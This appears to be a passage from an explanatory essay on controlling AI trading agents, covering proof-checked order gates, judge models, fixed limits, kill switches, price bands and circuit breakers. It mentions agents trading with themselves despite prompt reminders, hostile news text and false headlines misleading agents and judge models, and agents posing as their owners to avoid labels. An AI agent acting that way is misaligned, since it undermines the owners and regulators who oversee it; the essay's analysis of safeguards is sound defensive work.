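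The proof shows that the order's numbers satisfy the rule as written in Lean, but not that the Lean version means what the compliance officer meant. One of Rashie's examples is a rule against trades exceeding 10% of the firm's "available daily capital". Suppose a firm starts the day with $1 million and an agent tries to make ten purchases of $90,000 each.

| How the translation reads the rule | Purchases that pass | Total spent |
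|---|---|---|
| Each trade is at most 10% of the capital at the start of the day | 10 | $900,000 |
| Each trade is at most 10% of the capital still unspent | 2 | $180,000 |
| All the day's trades together are at most 10% of the capital | 1 | $90,000 |

All three versions are logically sound, so Lean would accept any of them and correctly prove that each approved purchase complies. But the first repeats the mistake of checking orders one at a time.

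The numbers given to a proof-checked gate can also be wrong. A gate that took the basket's value from Citigroup's faulty field would have accepted a proof that the value was below $100 million, because the field gave −$58 million.

Rashie acknowledges that translation is the main weakness and that an attacker could try to exploit it. Rashie proposes a fixed table that links each financial term to one symbol, and a trial period in which staff compare the system's decisions with human reviews without letting those decisions affect orders. The trial would be valuable because the proposal contains no measurements of how often translations are wrong. Its figure of about five microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of a system that decides who may access data, not from tests on trading orders.

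Rashie's legal argument is weaker. Rashie contends that a language model can't serve as a broker's filter because it can't guarantee compliance, and so fails the "exclusive control" requirement. But "exclusive control" concerns who controls the checks, and the rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed", not infallible. Rashie also presents the rule as a response to failures including Knight's in 2012, although the SEC adopted it in 2010. A proof checker wouldn't catch a factual error like this, because it tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises, not whether the premises are true.

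For a simple limit, proof adds little. An ordinary line of code that compares $90,000 with $100,000 is just as predictable and much easier for a compliance officer to read. Proof seems more useful for showing once, before deployment, that no sequence of orders can pass the gate and exceed the overall limit. *TradeGauntlet*'s short argument about the cap is this kind of proof because it covers every possible sequence of orders.

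### Reminders, second models and fixed rules

A reminder in the prompt is the easiest control to add, and Sonnet's results suggest it is worth trying. But it can't serve as a limit, because Sonnet still traded with itself in 2 of 30 sessions with the reminder, and hostile text in a news story can work against it.

A second model can judge each order before it goes out. Of the three controls, only this one might catch an order that is acceptable in size but wrong in purpose, such as one for options on 20,000 shares when the owner asked to cover 200. Rashie objects that such judges often add half a second or more to each decision and that careful wording can mislead them. But Rashie is promoting a rival product, and half a second hardly matters to an agent that decides once a minute. The objection about wording is more serious, particularly if the judge is given the same false headline as the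 agent. A judge can also raise false alarms, as the screening models did in Yang and colleagues' tests.

A judge gives even less protection against repeated attempts. If it catches 90% of forbidden orders and an attacker can get the agent to try 20 of them, the chance that it catches all 20 is only about 12%, assuming its mistakes are independent. A fixed limit of 500 shares blocks every larger order, however many times the attacker tries.

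Fixed rules can't check whether an order makes sense. If a false headline leads an agent to sell 200 shares at the market price, the order passes all six checks in this section. Fixed rules also work only if someone sets the right numbers and keeps them up to date, which Citigroup failed to do.

The three controls work best together if only the fixed rules can let an order through. The judge may block an order or send it to the owner, but it can't approve one that a fixed rule has rejected. If a false headline misled the judge, the agent could then sell 200 shares, but a fixed rule would still block a sale of 2,000.

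## Stopping an agent or a market

A gate rejects individual orders but leaves the agent running. If the agent itself is malfunctioning, as Knight's router was, someone has to stop it, and if prices are collapsing, an exchange may have to halt trading for everyone. Stops differ in who triggers them and how much trading they halt.

| Type of stop | Who triggers it | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | The agent's owner, firm or broker | New orders from one agent or firm, and sometimes its waiting orders |
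| Cancellation on disconnection | The trading venue, automatically | Waiting orders from a connection that has dropped |
| Pause in one security | The exchange that lists it | Trading in that security |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | All exchanges, under a shared rule | Trading in all shares |

None of these closes a position. Whatever the agent held before the stop, its owner still holds afterwards.

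### Kill switches and dropped connections

RTS 6, the EU regulation on algorithmic trading, requires an investment firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders at every venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that record, it could stop one agent only by cancelling all of the firm's orders. The US market-access rule doesn't mention a kill switch.

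A kill switch should work in a fixed sequence.

1. It blocks new orders. If it cancelled the waiting orders first, the agent might notice that they were gone and send them again.
2. It asks the venue to cancel the waiting orders.
3. It waits for confirmation, because an order can fill while the request to cancel it is on its way.
4. It compares the agent's record of its holdings with the broker's.

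The switch also has to be outside the model. Typing "stop trading" into the agent's instructions works only if the model reads the message and obeys it, and an agent that decides every four minutes may take that long to read it. Revoking the agent's login is more reliable, but the owner then needs a separate login to cancel any orders the agent left open.

Cancelling orders on disconnection protects a trader whose software has crashed and can't cancel them itself. The futures exchange CME offers a version that cancels orders valid only for the day but leaves those that are good until cancelled. A private investor's agent may get no such protection, because it connects to the exchange through a broker. If the investor's laptop crashes, the broker's connection stays up and the exchange keeps the orders. Giving each order a short expiry time solves this without anyone needing to detect the crash.

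### A stop halfway through a hedge

Suppose an agent buys $1 million of shares and plans to hedge them by selling $1 million of share-index futures, so that a general fall in the market would cost it almost nothing. Its order to sell the futures is still waiting just above the market price when someone pulls the kill switch. The market then falls by 5%.

| What the switch does | Approximate result |
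|---|---|
| Blocks new orders and cancels the futures order | −$50,000 |
| Blocks new orders and leaves the futures order waiting | −$50,000, because buyers never come up to its price |
| Lets separate software sell the futures at the market price before the fall | $0 |
| Sells the shares at once, at an average of 0.5% below the market price | −$5,000 |

In this case, the first option, which most people would expect from a kill switch, turns a nearly safe position into a large bet on the market.

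The software has to check the broker's record before completing the hedge, because the agent may not have bought the shares. If it hasn't, selling the futures creates a new $1 million short position, which loses $50,000 if the market rises by 5%.

A rule that allows only orders that reduce a position can also fail, because some venues apply it to each instrument separately. If the agent holds shares but no futures, selling futures would reduce its total risk, but the venue rejects the order because it opens a new position. The rule would correctly let the agent sell its shares.

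### What the owner must decide in advance

Stopping an agent safely requires four decisions, which its owner should make before the agent starts. For the hedging agent, they might look like this.

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Which orders to cancel | All orders to buy shares, but no order that protects an existing position until a replacement is ready |
| What happens to open positions | Separate software compares the position with the broker's record, then completes the hedge or sells the shares, whichever is cheaper |
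| Who takes over | A named person with a separate login, and a fixed program if that person doesn't answer within two minutes |
| How trading resumes | A second person approves the restart after someone has found the fault, and the agent starts with a tenth of its usual limits |

How to stop an agent safely depends on the position it holds. An agent that has bought shares with cash and has no hedge can cancel its open orders and wait, because it can lose no more than it paid for the shares. If it has sold an uncovered call, it cannot safely wait, because its possible loss is unlimited until someone buys the option back.

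The owner can use this to choose strategies as well as switches. If the agent hedges in $50,000 steps, buying some shares and then selling the matching futures before it buys more, a stop never leaves more than $50,000 unhedged. The extra trades raise trading costs, but they limit the loss from the same 5% fall to about $2,500.

### US price bands and market-wide halts

US exchanges limit how far a share's price can move within a few minutes, under a system called limit up-limit down. It sets a band around a reference price, normally the average trade price over the past five minutes. The band is 5% either way for the largest companies and many exchange-traded funds, and 10% for most other shares that cost more than $3. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and some bands double near the close.

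In the first section, an agent sold 1,000 shares with a limit of $9.40 and pushed the price down by 6%. With a reference price of $10.00 and a 5% band, no share could trade below $9.50.

1. The agent sells 550 shares at $10.00 and $9.97, as before.
2. The next buyer, G, bids $9.40, which is outside the band. The exchange doesn't match the remaining 450 shares with G, and may show them for sale at $9.50.
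3. If nobody buys them and the agent doesn't cancel within 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for at least five minutes.

A thinly traded share like this one would probably have the 10% band, and then the sale at $9.40 would go through.

Market-wide circuit breakers depend on how far the S&P 500 share index has fallen from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
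|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | Another 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

A 7% fall has halted the market four times under these thresholds, all in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But the group couldn't observe how the same days would have gone without halts, and on three of the four the index closed more than 7% down.

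### 24 August 2015: pausing the parts of a connected market

Pausing one security can disrupt others whose prices depend on it. The shares of an exchange-traded fund, for example, trade on an exchange, and arbitrage normally keeps their price close to the value of the fund's holdings.

On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China. Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late, and others soon hit their price bands. Traders therefore couldn't value the shares held by exchange-traded funds or trade those shares as a hedge, and many stopped bidding for the funds. The price of one fund that held the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts briefly fell by over 40%, while the index was down by only about 5%.

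SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses that day in 471 shares and funds. Most of the pauses were in funds. The pauses gave buyers time to return, but each one also removed a price that traders needed to value other assets. The index never fell far enough to trigger the market-wide breaker, which would have paused trading in shares and funds at the same time.

An agent with a stop-loss on such a fund could have sold for little more than half of what the holdings were worth. Before selling, an agent can compare the fund's price with an estimate of the holdings' value, and wait if the gap is 40%. It should also check that the estimate doesn't rest on old prices for shares that haven't opened for trading.

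The exchanges later changed how paused securities reopen. Trading now resumes only after the listing exchange holds a reopening auction. If buyers and sellers are too far apart on price, the exchange extends the pause and widens the range of prices it will accept.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would end it for the day.

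On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell by 5% soon after lunch, and trading halted for 15 minutes. About six minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7%. On 7 January, the fall reached 7% within about two minutes of the restart, and the market closed after less than 15 minutes of actual trading. The regulator withdrew the breaker that evening. It said the breaker hadn't been the main cause of the falls but had drawn prices towards the threshold.

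The thresholds were close together. Once trading resumed at a 5% loss, a further fall of two percentage points would stop everyone from trading until the next day. In the US, the market would have to fall another six points after the first halt to trigger the second, which would last only 15 minutes.

The two days are still weak evidence that the circuit breaker caused the falls. Chinese investors were also worried about a weakening currency and expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to expire. On 11 January, with no circuit breaker in place, the main Shanghai index again fell by over 5%.

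### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

The Chinese regulator was describing the magnet effect, in which traders sell early because they fear a halt, and so make it more likely. Suppose a fund must raise cash. If it waits an hour and the market stays open, buyers will probably return and it will get a price 1% better. If the market closes first, it will have to sell tomorrow for 4% less. Let p be the chance of a halt. Waiting is better only if

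(1 − p) × 1% > p × 4%,

or p below 20%. As the index approaches the threshold, p rises past 20% and the fund sells at once. Its sale lowers the price and raises p for everybody else.

If a shorter halt shuts the fund out for a few minutes and costs it only 0.25%, the fund should wait unless the chance of a halt is over 80%. Traders therefore have the strongest reason to rush when a long halt would trigger just below the current price.

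*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) gave an early version of this theory. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which some investors hold more shares than they would want to be stuck with during a halt. These investors sell shares as the threshold approaches, which raises volatility and the chance of a halt. In the same model, the breaker also narrows the daily price range, so it achieves part of its purpose.

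Evidence for the magnet effect in real markets is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied shares in Taiwan, where daily limits capped how far each share's price could rise or fall. Prices accelerated strongly towards the upper limit but only weakly towards the lower one, so the effect was weaker for the selling rush that worries regulators. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that hit its limit went into a short call auction. This fits the calculation above, since a trader in Spain who fails to trade before the limit is hit waits only minutes.

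The US halts of 2020 provide little evidence about whether traders rush to trade before a halt, because three of the four came within six minutes of the opening, which left hardly any time for a rush to develop.

Trading agents could strengthen the effect, because an agent that knows the thresholds can do the fund's calculation every second. They could also weaken it. An agent that has no deadline that day and can trade in the reopening auction loses almost nothing from a 15-minute halt, and its owner can state this in the mandate.

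### The Bank of England's idea of a market-wide off switch

The Bank of England has been considering whether markets need a stop designed for AI. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said that Project Logos, the simulated market described earlier, could explore guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches that would "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty ..." She raised this as a question and did not propose a design. The project could also examine whether markets with many agents are resilient enough without such a switch, and whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives.

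At the end of September, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported a similar call by Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor. An "AI kill switch" can mean switching a model off everywhere or only keeping it out of the market, and these would have very different effects.

The Bank of England's committee doesn't seem to think the need is immediate. According to Business Quarter, it sees only limited use of agents in the most important financial functions, and wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority. The Bank had told Parliament in April that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly".

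The switch would be a larger change in the UK than in the US, because London has no index-based halt. Its main exchange instead pauses trading in individual shares and holds an auction in each.

### Which orders would the switch stop?

To stop only AI agents, an authority has to know which orders they sent. EU law already requires trading venues to be able to identify which orders algorithms generated, and which algorithm generated each one, using labels that the venues' members attach. But the labels don't show whether an algorithm is a language model or a fixed formula, and many orders come from systems somewhere between the two.

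| How the order came about | Would a switch for AI orders stop it? |
|---|---|
| An agent sends it through a broker's agent interface | Yes, if the broker labels it |
| An agent logs in to the broker's website with its owner's password | Probably not, because it looks like the owner's order |
| A model chooses the shares and a fixed algorithm sells them | That depends on the definition |
| A model prepares the order and a person approves it | That depends on the definition |
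| A person types in an order that a chatbot recommended | No |

If 400 people follow the same chatbot's advice, their orders could move the price as far as orders from 400 agents, and no label would show that the people were following a chatbot.

Registration would help with the first two rows. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, where the Bank's staff publish their own views, discusses controls on payments. These include compulsory registration of digital wallets that agents control, caps on the value agents can move, and powers prepared in advance to cut agents off in dangerous situations. Authorities could relax these controls if fears about agents prove exaggerated. Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions already restrict outside software from automatically accessing customers' accounts.

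But if labelled agents might be cut off in a crash, owners have a reason to use unlabelled ones. Either the label would need to bring some benefit, such as faster access or clearer rights to compensation, or brokers would have to refuse unlabelled agents.

Another difficulty is deciding when an agent is "faulty". The agents that crashed Wang and Saxena's simulated market on a false headline had no fault that a technician could have found in time. A switch that required proof of a fault would come too late, so the trigger would have to be something measurable in the market, such as how fast prices are falling.

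### What happens when the buyers are AI too

Switching off AI agents removes their buy orders along with their sell orders. Suppose traders want to sell 5,000 shares a minute, and market makers and others have orders waiting to buy 10,000. Without new buyers, the orders last two minutes. Let s be the share of the selling that comes from AI agents and b their share of the waiting buy orders. After the switch, the buy orders last

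10,000 × (1 − b) ÷ (5,000 × (1 − s)) minutes.

| AI share of selling | AI share of buy orders | Time until the buy orders run out |
|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 60% | 4 minutes |
| 60% | 60% | 2 minutes |
| 30% | 60% | 1 minute 9 seconds |

Switching off AI agents slows a fall in prices only if they account for a larger proportion of the selling than of the buying. An authority might not know these proportions until it had studied the crash. In May 2010, firms that switched off their own automated trading helped to leave some stocks with almost no buyers.

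Exempting market makers would keep their buy orders in the market, but a faulty market maker could then keep trading too. Letting agents send only orders that reduce their own risk would be worse. That rule makes it safer for each owner to stop an agent, but in a crash most risk-reducing orders are sales, so it would add to the cascade of selling.

The authority could instead ask a model's supplier to cut off access. That would stop the model from generating new orders, but unfilled orders would stay in the market and hedges would be left half-finished. It would also interrupt every bank that uses the same model for coding or customer service.

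Pausing trading for everyone avoids most of these problems. It needs no labels, it doesn't favour one kind of trader, and sellers can't keep trading while the buyers are switched off. During the pause, brokers could disconnect particular agents after checking their positions, and trading could then reopen with an auction. This seems a better starting point than a switch for removing AI agents from a market that is still running. An AI-specific power would still be useful for cutting off one known agent at several brokers at once.

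### How an agent should behave in a halt

An agent can mistake a trading halt for a stable price. If trading halts at $9.50 during a fall, a model that receives that price five minutes in a row might treat the fall as over. The agent's software should therefore report the halt to the model and mark the price as out of date.

The software should also stop orders from piling up during a trading pause. If the agent decides once a minute to sell 100 shares, and the software stores each order until trading resumes, a five-minute pause produces a sale of 500 shares. The software should discard these orders and let the agent decide again with fresh information.

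The pause is a good time to check the news that started the fall, consult the owner, or find out which of the agent's orders are still waiting. Selling related securities that are still trading needs more care. It may be a sensible hedge, but it can also spread the fall, as happened between the funds and their holdings in 2015.

In the reopening auction, the agent should use a limit order. Suppose it holds 200 shares, and other traders have sent market orders to sell 800. Buyers want 600 shares at up to $9.45 and another 500 at up to $8.80. If the agent also sends a market order, 1,000 shares trade at $8.80 and it receives $1,760. If it instead sets a limit of $9.40, it keeps its shares, and the other 800 still trade at $8.80. The agent's gate may need a new price band first. A band of 3% around the last trade at $9.50 would reject any order below about $9.22, even if every other trader now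 agreed on $8.80.

Exchanges usually publish an expected clearing price while orders arrive. The agent shouldn't send an order just to see how that price changes and then cancel it, since that would mislead other traders as spoofing does. If it has no deadline, it can skip the auction and wait until continuous trading has settled, provided its owner can bear another fall in price.
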